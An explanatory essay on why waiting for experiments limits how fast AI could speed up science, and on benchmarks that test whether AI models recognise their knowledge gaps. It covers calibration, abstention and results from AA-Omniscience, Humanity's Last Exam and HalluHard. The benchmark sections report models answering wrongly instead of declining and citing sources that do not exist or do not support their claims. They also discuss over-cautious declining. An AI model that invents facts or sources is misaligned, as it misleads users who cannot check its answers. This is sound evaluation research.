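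Suppose a drug causes some harm at a rate of *r* cases per person-year, and researchers follow patients for a total of *N* person-years. The chance that they see no cases is about e<sup>−*rN*</sup>, which is about 5% when *rN* is 3. So if the true rate were 3/*N* or more, they would see no cases at most 5% of the time. When they see none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

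To show that a harm strikes fewer than 1 in 10,000 people a year, researchers therefore need 30,000 person-years without a case. They could get them in several ways:

- 3,000 people for ten years
- 30,000 people for one year
- 360,000 people for one month

The rule treats these as equal because it assumes that the risk is the same in the first month as in the tenth year. That assumption fails for smoking, because lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. If researchers followed 360,000 young people for a month after they took up smoking, they would have 30,000 person-years of data but would probably find no lung cancer that smoking had caused. The result would be falsely reassuring, and following more people for the same month would not correct it.

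The rule also needs a harm that hardly ever happens without the drug. Heart attacks are common anyway, so researchers have to compare two groups, often very large ones, to find out whether a drug causes a few more.

### A thousand times faster, and still seven years

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can share. The general form of his argument, *Amdahl's law*, applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. For a research project:

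total time = waiting + thinking / *s*

where *s* is how many times faster the thinking has become. Take a ten-year project with three years of thinking and seven of waiting.

| | Waiting (years) | Thinking (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Thinking a thousand times faster | 7 | 0.003 | 7.003 |
| Waiting cut to two years | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.003 | 2.003 |

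Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another 0.003 years, or about a day. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the same general point, that a fixed time per test limits how fast research can progress, however intelligent the researcher is.

People who expect AI to advance science very quickly accept this arithmetic. The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The dispute is therefore over how far intelligence can shorten the seven years.

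Amdahl's law applies to how long one project takes, not to how many projects run at once. If a thousand teams start together and each needs seven years, they will produce a thousand results after seven years and none before then.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word *thinkism* in late 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he argues against a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has self-assembling nanotechnology two days later. Kelly imagines people recognising such an AI on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day.

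His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The existing scientific literature does not contain enough data to show how cells age or how to stop them.
2. Thinking about missing data does not produce it, so somebody has to do more experiments.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because the metabolism of cells sets the pace.
4. A computer simulation of a cell could run faster, but somebody would have to check it against real cells, which takes as long as the cells take.

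Kelly makes the same point about physics, arguing that people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps greatly, and objects only to the idea of instant results.

The fourth step seems right. The first is a guess about what the existing data contain, and one part of the scenario he mocked has since gone better than he might have expected. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences, often in minutes, where a laboratory might need months for one. AlphaFold needed no new experiments for this, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years.

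*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives older examples of people who had what they needed for an invention and failed to see it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. The reply lists four ways to speed up experiments: make each one faster, make it more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose more useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. That may well be true in some fields, but ten experiments run one after another, each lasting ten years, would still take a century.

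### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and that of the people Kelly criticised. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He asks what an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could achieve if millions of copies worked together, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. More intelligence adds little once something else has run short, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.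 The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Even so, he guesses that such an AI could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, mainly because people could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He adds that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck or long experiments.

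This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers who have made one great discovery usually get better laboratories, more money and the best students, which help them make the next one. Examples like CRISPR are also easy to find with hindsight, whereas nobody can list the ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s and led nowhere. Amodei says he is guessing, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in high expectations.

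He treats waiting carefully, though. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The average speed could be the same, but experiments take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what nobody could have deduced. If an advance needs four rounds of one-year experiments, no number of laboratories can produce it in one year, but a million laboratories could each produce a different advance in four.

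Under Amdahl's law, a single project can go ten times faster, as in Amodei's estimate, only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the project's present length. The seven years of waiting in the earlier example would have to be cut to less than one. Amodei thinks that about a year from start to finish is possible for a drug that works very well. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits are hard to detect. An effect half as large does need about four times as many patients. But a larger effect mostly reduces the number of patients needed. If a drug completely prevents a disease of old age, a trial may still take years to show this if the participants are 50.

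### Six ways to wait less

If Anyone Builds It agrees that even a civilisation of geniuses would sometimes wait for results, but argues that they would treat the waiting as a problem to solve. It gives six ways to solve it, each of which can work under a condition that the page mostly leaves out.

| Way to wait less | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Think harder about old observations | Robots that learn to move partly or wholly in simulation | The old observations contain the answer |
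| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Heating a plastic to see how it will age | The fast test agrees with the slow one |
| Run many quick, unreliable tests at once | A hundred cheap thermometers in place of one good one | The tests do not all err in the same direction |
| Test many things in one experiment | A field trial of several fertilisers in different combinations | Somebody can separate the effects afterwards |
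| Build something that experiments faster | A bacterium that makes every drug on a list | Building it takes less time than it saves |
| Design for every possible outcome | A satellite that works whichever theory is right | There are few possible outcomes |

The third condition matters a great deal in medicine. If a hundred thermometers are each wrong by a random amount, their average is about ten times more accurate than a single reading, but if they all read two degrees too high, so does the average. Experiments on mice can have the same problem. If mice and people react differently to a drug, a hundred mouse experiments may all mislead.

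Space probes partly support the claim that more thought can replace experiments. Software engineers can test a change in minutes, so they experiment constantly and fix what breaks. A probe is expensive and nobody can repair it in flight, so engineers think for much longer before launch and equip it with instruments that they can use in ways they have not yet planned. But NASA's New Horizons probe took nine years to reach Pluto, and more thought on the ground after launch would not have got it there sooner.

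The page also uses the example of the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years thanks to better methods and machines. The project is a good example of people removing a delay, but this kind of delay was easy to remove because DNA does not need to mature and laboratories can read thousands of fragments at once. To learn how a gene affects people at age 80, researchers still have to find people who are already 80 or wait for younger people to reach that age.

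### Einstein's eight years

The page's other main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to the page, the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured how the Sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse, but this delay held up no real scientific progress. Careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. A civilisation with spaceflight could also have tested general relativity in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites.

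Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before it was confirmed. The gap is eight years only if we count from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct size. A German expedition set out to test that prediction at an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained the astronomers. If they had made the measurement, it might well have counted against him.

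The corrected dates support the page's argument in one way. Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, so he spent eight years thinking, and the test took less than half as long. Someone who thought a thousand times faster would have saved most of the total time.

Mercury is a less helpful example. The old observations did contain the answer, but astronomers had needed many decades of them to notice the error in the planet's predicted orbit, which is about a hundredth of a degree per century. People in 1915 did not have to wait because earlier astronomers had already done so. Similarly, if doctors have prescribed a drug since 1990, a clever system might learn a great deal about its ten-year effects from old records without waiting for a new trial, but no such records exist for a drug that patients first take today.

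The page's example of designing for every outcome is GPS. According to the page, engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that did not. In the usual account, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried one atomic clock, with a correction for relativity that could be switched on from the ground. Engineers left the correction off for about three weeks, saw the clock drift almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched the correction on. They could prepare for both outcomes because there were only two and the correction was cheap. Ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties would produce 1,024 combinations, and a doctor who is unsure which of ten drugs will help a patient cannot safely give all ten.

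### What three frames of an apple could reveal

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, makes a famous claim about how much a sufficiently intelligent system can learn from data it already has. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

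In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code that contains pictures of another universe, and the people of an unusually clever Earth work out that universe's physics from them. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, because each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one of about a million equally likely theories, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near the limit.

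A computational physicist who writes as titotal has tried to show that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should drift together, but far too little for a webcam to detect. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives a force of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. This force would move each apple by roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post's own figure is about ten times smaller because of a calculation error, which does not affect the argument.)

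The video shows that things fall at a steadily increasing speed, which many theories predict. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object vastly heavier than anything in the picture, so a system that prefers simple theories should rank it low. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a closed room to keep out draughts. Nobody could have made that measurement by accident. Extra frames hardly help, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds little to the first twenty.

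Some of this criticism is misdirected. The post takes Yudkowsky to mean that the system would think Newton's theory very likely and general relativity fairly likely, but he wrote only that it would have general relativity under consideration. The example of the accelerating spaceship even supports his argument. Einstein began from the observation that someone in a closed, accelerating box could not tell its motion from gravity, so a brilliant mathematician who considered the spaceship might well arrive at something like general relativity.

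But a list of theories that includes the right one is of little use. A system needs to know which theory is right before it can set the clocks on a satellite, and the apple doesn't provide enough evidence to tell. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a computer scientist, gives a simpler example. If the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second is female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third from that. According to the essay, working out what the data do imply also takes time, because each inference builds on earlier ones. Intelligent systems seem to skip steps only because they reuse what they have already learned.

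*Think Twice* reports that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this because they had seen pictures of him before. Someone who had never heard of Napoleon would have learned almost nothing from the same portrait.

Yudkowsky's own story also involves a good deal of waiting. After the first picture, the scientists have two main theories. Ten years of thinking doesn't settle which is right, but the second picture lets them rule one out within about two minutes. The third picture, another ten years later, forces a major change to the surviving theory.

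### When a quick measurement replaces a slow outcome

Of the six ways to wait less, medicine relies most on finding a faster test. A *surrogate measure* is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of a slow outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, they may measure cholesterol after three months instead of heart attacks after ten years.

The best-known failure involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this worked. It first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, the surrogate measure of success, and only then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo.

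Researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, after patients had taken part for ten months on average. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flecainide or encainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

If the patients on the drugs had died at the placebo group's rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the drugs probably killed around 37 people in the trial alone. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, puts the risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat at 3.6 times that on placebo, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 7.9.

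Measuring the real outcome took less than a year in this case. Doctors had avoided that wait by relying on the surrogate, and for years nobody knew what the drugs were doing to patients like these.

A more intelligent doctor might have partly foreseen this by giving more weight to the known risk that such drugs could sometimes cause irregular heartbeats as well as prevent them. But it is hard to see how anyone could have known without a trial which effect would be greater. Trials have also revealed unexpected benefits. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, notes that unexpected trial results led doctors to use beta-blockers widely in heart failure. Doctors had long avoided using them for this condition because they weaken the heartbeat.

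Philosophers of medicine disagree about the lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how Jeremy Howick and others use the case to argue that evidence from trials is better than reasoning about how the body works. Bennett Holman replies that the case does not support such a general conclusion, because the companies that sold the drugs had distorted the evidence. If he is right, better reasoning from honest evidence might have achieved more than the usual account suggests. The 2026 review criticises doctors for later applying the result to people with other heart diseases. CAST had not studied those patients, so its result could not settle the question for them.

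In HIV drug trials, the amount of virus in a patient's blood can work as a surrogate for AIDS or death. Untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so a trial that waited for either outcome would be very slow. The amount of virus changes within weeks of starting an effective drug. In the 1990s, researchers found that patients whose virus levels fell further were less likely to develop AIDS or die. Regulators now usually approve HIV drugs based on whether they keep the virus suppressed for 48 weeks.

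The HIV surrogate worked because the virus causes the disease and the drugs help by stopping the virus. The heartbeat surrogate failed because extra heartbeats may be mostly a sign of a damaged heart, so removing them leaves the damage in place, and because the drugs had a second effect that the surrogate did not measure. These explanations are easy to give afterwards, but the doctors who prescribed flecainide also had a plausible explanation of why it should work. In both cases, people learned whether to trust the quick measurement by comparing it with the slow outcome, so somebody had to wait for that outcome at least once.

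Amodei hopes for a quick measure of human ageing, which would let researchers test drugs against ageing without waiting decades. Scientists could look for one in blood samples that hospitals froze in the 1990s, because they can find out which donors are still alive. That would show which measurements predict a long life, but not whether a drug that improves one of those measurements makes people live longer. Doctors in the 1980s wrongly assumed that drugs that reduced extra heartbeats would make patients live longer.

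### How long a drug takes to design and to test

Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a drug, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna, an American company, finished designing its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it nine months later, in December. If an AI had designed the same vaccine in a second, people would have had it only a few days sooner.

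The main trial went quickly because it had about 30,000 volunteers and so many people were catching the virus. These conditions helped researchers count infections, but not find out how long the protection would last.

Amodei thinks that regulators should arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months. Volunteers in Moderna's trial had two doses four weeks apart and needed about two more weeks for the full effect. Even if all of them had received their first dose on the same day, a two-month schedule would have left researchers less than three weeks to count infections and check the results.

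Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, was among the first drugs to reach patients for which AI had helped choose both the target in the body and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, reported that going from the target to a candidate molecule took about 18 months. Tests in people began around the start of 2022. In June 2025, researchers published results from 71 patients who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less.

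By then, human tests had taken more than twice as long as the design, and larger trials were still to come. The result is encouraging, but 12 weeks is short for a disease that people live with for years, and the volume of air is a surrogate for the longer life and easier breathing that patients most want. AI could still save years by picking drugs that are less likely to fail in trials, but there are too few results so far to tell whether it does.

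### Mathematics, where thought can replace the wait

Almost none of this applies to mathematics. Proving a theorem doesn't require patients or particle colliders, and a program such as Lean can check a proof once someone has written it in the program's formal language. If the ten-year project in the earlier example involved only its three years of thinking, thinking a thousand times faster would shorten it to about 26 hours.

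Over eleven days in October 2026, work on Busy Beaver numbers halved the record for the smallest machine whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle. The work did not require waiting for any process outside a computer.

Mathematicians can sometimes work out what a machine will do without waiting for it to run. One five-state Turing machine takes more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps to settle into its loop, far too many for any computer to run, but they proved that it never stops. They could do this because they knew all of the machine's rules. Biologists don't know all the rules of a human cell, so their calculations might leave something out, and they have to check them against real cells.

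When a mathematical proof is not in a form that a computer can check, other mathematicians have to read it, which can take months or years.

Quick feedback also makes it easier to develop good judgement. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions in which experience does and does not lead to good judgement. Mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters were among those who performed well, and parole officers, student admissions staff and clinical psychologists were among those who performed badly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while admissions staff may wait years to learn how a student did and never learn how rejected applicants would have done.

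Sotala still expects that AI could improve substantially on human judgement, because there is no evidence that people are close to the limit. But an AI system needs feedback as well. It can attempt thousands of proofs in a day and learn from whether each one is correct, but if it predicts the ten-year effects of new drugs, it has to wait ten years to find out whether its first predictions were right. Its success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that its predictions about drugs are right.

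## Testing whether a system recognises its gaps

Many questions already have known answers, and a tester can use them to check quite directly whether an AI system recognises its gaps. The tester asks the system a few hundred of these questions, records its stated confidence in each answer, and counts how often it was right.

### Running the test

1. Choose questions with answers that somebody can check, from easy to very hard. If they are all easy, the system has few gaps to recognise. If they are all too hard, a system that declines everything looks perfect.
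2. Tell the system that it may decline, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.
3. Have it state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer.
4. Grade each reply as right, wrong or declined. A person can do this, or a second model whose grades a person has checked on a sample.
5. Compare the grades with the abstentions and the confidence.
6. In a separate run, have the system give its best guess on the questions it declined.

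Testers often leave out the last step, but without it they cannot tell whether a system declines because it has a gap in its knowledge or because it is overly cautious.

### Two systems, 100 questions

Suppose two systems receive the same 100 questions. A question counts as *missed* if the system answers it wrongly or abstains.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | 43 | 10 |
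| Abstained | 2 | 40 |
| *Accuracy*: right answers out of all questions | 55% | 50% |
| *Precision when answering*: right answers out of all answers | 56% | 83% |
| Share of missed questions answered wrongly | 96% | 20% |

A ranking by accuracy would put A first, but A almost never indicates when it doesn't have the right answer. Someone who asks about a medicine and cannot check the reply has a 44% chance of being misled each time A answers, compared with 17% for B.

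With only 100 questions, each accuracy figure could be off by about 10 points by chance, so A's five-point lead is little evidence that it is more accurate. The difference in precision is too big to be due to chance.

The table doesn't show whether B was right to abstain 40 times. Suppose B is made to guess on those questions and gets 6 right. Then 34 of its abstentions spared the user a wrong answer and 6 withheld a right one, which seems worthwhile for most purposes. If it got 30 right, B could answer far more questions than its abstentions suggest, as seemed to be the case for GPT-5 with Qian and colleagues' economic figures.

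### Comparing confidence with results

Abstaining is all or nothing, whereas confidence comes in degrees. Suppose A used three levels of confidence for its 98 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 27 points |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 33% | 27 points |

The *calibration error* is the average gap, with each row counted according to its number of answers:

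(50 × 27 + 30 × 30 + 18 × 27) / 98 ≈ 28 points

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root (the *RMS calibration error*), which gives large gaps more weight. For A, this error is also 28.

A separate question is whether A is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. A's AUROC is 0.64, which is not much better than chance.

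A system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. If an engineer subtracted 28 points from each of A's confidence levels, they would become 67%, 52% and 32%, and A would be almost perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC would still be 0.64, because the order of the answers would not have changed. Overconfidence by a steady amount is therefore easy to correct once somebody has measured it. Poor ranking is a worse fault, because no cut-off then separates the answers to trust from the ones to check.

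### Two methods from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried two ways of getting confidence estimates from Anthropic models with 0.8 billion to 52 billion weights.

In one test, the model answered a question and then judged its own answer. The researchers showed it the question again with the proposed answer ("George Washington was the first president") and two options, true and false. They took the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence.

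In the other method, the model estimated its confidence before proposing an answer. The researchers had a model attempt each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of attempts that were right. They then trained it to predict that share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

Larger models did better with both methods. The answers that the largest model judged more likely true than false were right much more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Models also judged a short answer more accurately after seeing five of their own attempts at the question, perhaps because disagreement among the attempts is a sign of error. But the researchers had to show the models worked examples first, because without them P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%.

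The results for P(IK) were worse on tasks unlike the ones used in training. These are the AUROC figures for the largest model:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.62 | 0.75 |

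A model trained on trivia to judge when it might be wrong did little better than chance at identifying which passages it could complete, and gave low confidence to nearly all of them. Broader training helped, even with school maths problems, which neither version had trained on. On those problems, the trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident and the broadly trained version was overconfident.

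P(IK) may not measure self-knowledge, because a model could do quite well by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different texts and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. When only the first model was right, its average confidence was 46% and the second's was 41%. When only the second was right, the first's average confidence was 41% and the second's was 48%. So each model had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were only 5 and 7 points, and most of what each had learned seems to have been about the questions.

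P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, though they had not trained the model to take such articles into account.

Nearly all these results come from models that developers had not yet trained to chat. Training one model on people's ratings of its replies made its probabilities too extreme. Applying the same adjustment across three different tests largely corrected this, much as subtracting 28 points would correct system A.

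### Two leaders with opposite habits

The broadest current test of factual gaps comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A typical question asks how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. They aren't asked to give their confidence as a percentage, so the test measures abstention but not calibration.

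Another language model grades the replies as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. System A would score 12 and system B 40, which reverses their order by accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also publish a "hallucination rate", the share of missed questions that a system answered wrongly. They count partly right answers as missed.

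When the test began in November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the most right, 39% each, but on the remaining questions they gave wrong answers 64% and 81% of the time, respectively, instead of declining. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points, although it got only 36% right.

A year later the scores are far higher. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of those it did not get right. Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. That rate and its net score imply that it got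 about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong.

These two models closely resemble A and B. Fable 5.1 knows more, but about 25% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. If Carbon drafts a contract without looking anything up, the user will have to find a missing fact elsewhere more often than with Fable 5.1, but will much less often discover later that a fact was invented.

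The hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. That model has only about a billion weights, so it can't store much, and a model can get a rate like that by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%, but it was not among the three best on net score, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right.

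### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) requires each model to state its confidence along with its answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected the exam's 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. They described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026).

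According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first models tested got under 10% of questions right, with RMS calibration errors above 80 points. By late November 2026, the best model got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points, and the worst listed got 2.7% right with an error of 89.

The leader's much lower calibration error could come entirely from knowing more, with no improvement in self-knowledge and no change in how sure it sounds. A model that claimed 93% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 90 points if it got 2.7% right, and about 38 points if it got 54.8% right. Those are almost exactly the errors of the worst and best models on the list.

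The better evidence comes from models with similar accuracy, because it shows that calibration can differ greatly even when knowledge does not. The second and third models on the list got 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. The third model's error was almost as large as the roughly 54 points it would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. The second clearly lowered its confidence on many of the questions it missed. Further down the list, one model got 20% right with an error of 34 points, and another got 22% right with an error of 72.

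HLE probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in general, because contributors had to submit questions that several leading models of the time failed. Suppose a well-calibrated doctor makes a hundred diagnoses at 80% confidence and gets twenty wrong. An exam made up of only those twenty cases would make her look extremely overconfident. The effect should be weaker for newer models, since nobody used them to select the questions, but newer models often get the same questions wrong as earlier ones.

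Some of the official answers may also be wrong. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's organisers partly confirmed this. If a model gives the true answer at 95% confidence but the answer key is wrong, the scoring treats the model as badly overconfident. The organisers have since been correcting a separate version of the exam.

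### Long answers with sources

People often want more from a model than a number or a name. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, medical guidelines, research and programming, using 950 opening questions. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. In the first three subjects, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judging system looked up and read the sources. A claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, the judging system checked for invented software packages and commands.

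| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | not tested |

These failure rates are averages across the four subjects. A true claim also fails if the model cites the wrong source for it, so the 60% rate for Opus 4.5 doesn't mean that 60% of what it says is false. Requiring citations also forces a model without a search tool to recall references from memory, which it is bad at. A reader who checked a claim the model made without web search could expect, more often than not, to find that the cited source didn't support it.

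On the research questions, web search removed most of Opus 4.5's bad references, cutting the share of claims with one from 39% to 7%. The share of claims that the source failed to support fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. A model can find the right paper and still invent what is in it, and this mistake is harder to spot because the link works. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, which is necessary for reading many research papers. Web search did not improve Opus 4.5's programming answers, where the failure rate was 26% without it and 29% with it.

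On tasks that required citing sources, models got worse as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply turned up again later. A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so it tends to build on a mistake instead of detecting it. In programming, the failure rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The researchers checked their judge against two graduate students, who agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time, which is decent. But the check covered only about 120 claims from ten replies, all to the research questions, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

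Developers' own figures can look very different. Fan and colleagues quote one from the GPT-5 *system card*, the report on the model's tests that OpenAI published with it. Without web search, models in the GPT-5 family got only about 1% of their facts wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. Both results can be right, because a model that makes almost no errors on well-documented topics can still make up the details of a paper with ten citations. A low error rate in a system card is therefore useful only to a buyer who knows what the questions were about.

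Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about invented works and real but obscure ones, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest this is because obscure works appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones do not appear at all. If so, a model that correctly refuses to describe a made-up festival may still invent the programme of a small real one.

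### Fewer gaps, or better recognised?

Newer models have fewer gaps. Artificial Analysis reports that the highest accuracy on the original version of AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026 and 67% that September. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these. It is less clear whether models recognise their remaining gaps any better. The figures below compare the best-scoring model at launch with the most accurate one ten months later, both from Anthropic and tested on the original version. Most of these figures are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a few points.

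| | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 67% |
| Wrong | 31% | 24% |
| Precision when answering | 54% | 74% |
| Share of missed questions answered wrongly | 49% | 73% |

A user is better off with Fable 5.1 than with its predecessor, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But all of that improvement comes from its greater knowledge. When Fable 5.1 lacks the right answer, it is more likely than its predecessor to give a wrong one.

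The comparison may be unfair to the newer model, because the two models missed different sets of questions. Perhaps the older model sensibly declined many obscure questions that the newer one has since learned to answer, leaving the newer one with the traps, where a false answer looks convincing. Comparing the models on the questions both missed would settle this, but that can't be done from the published totals.

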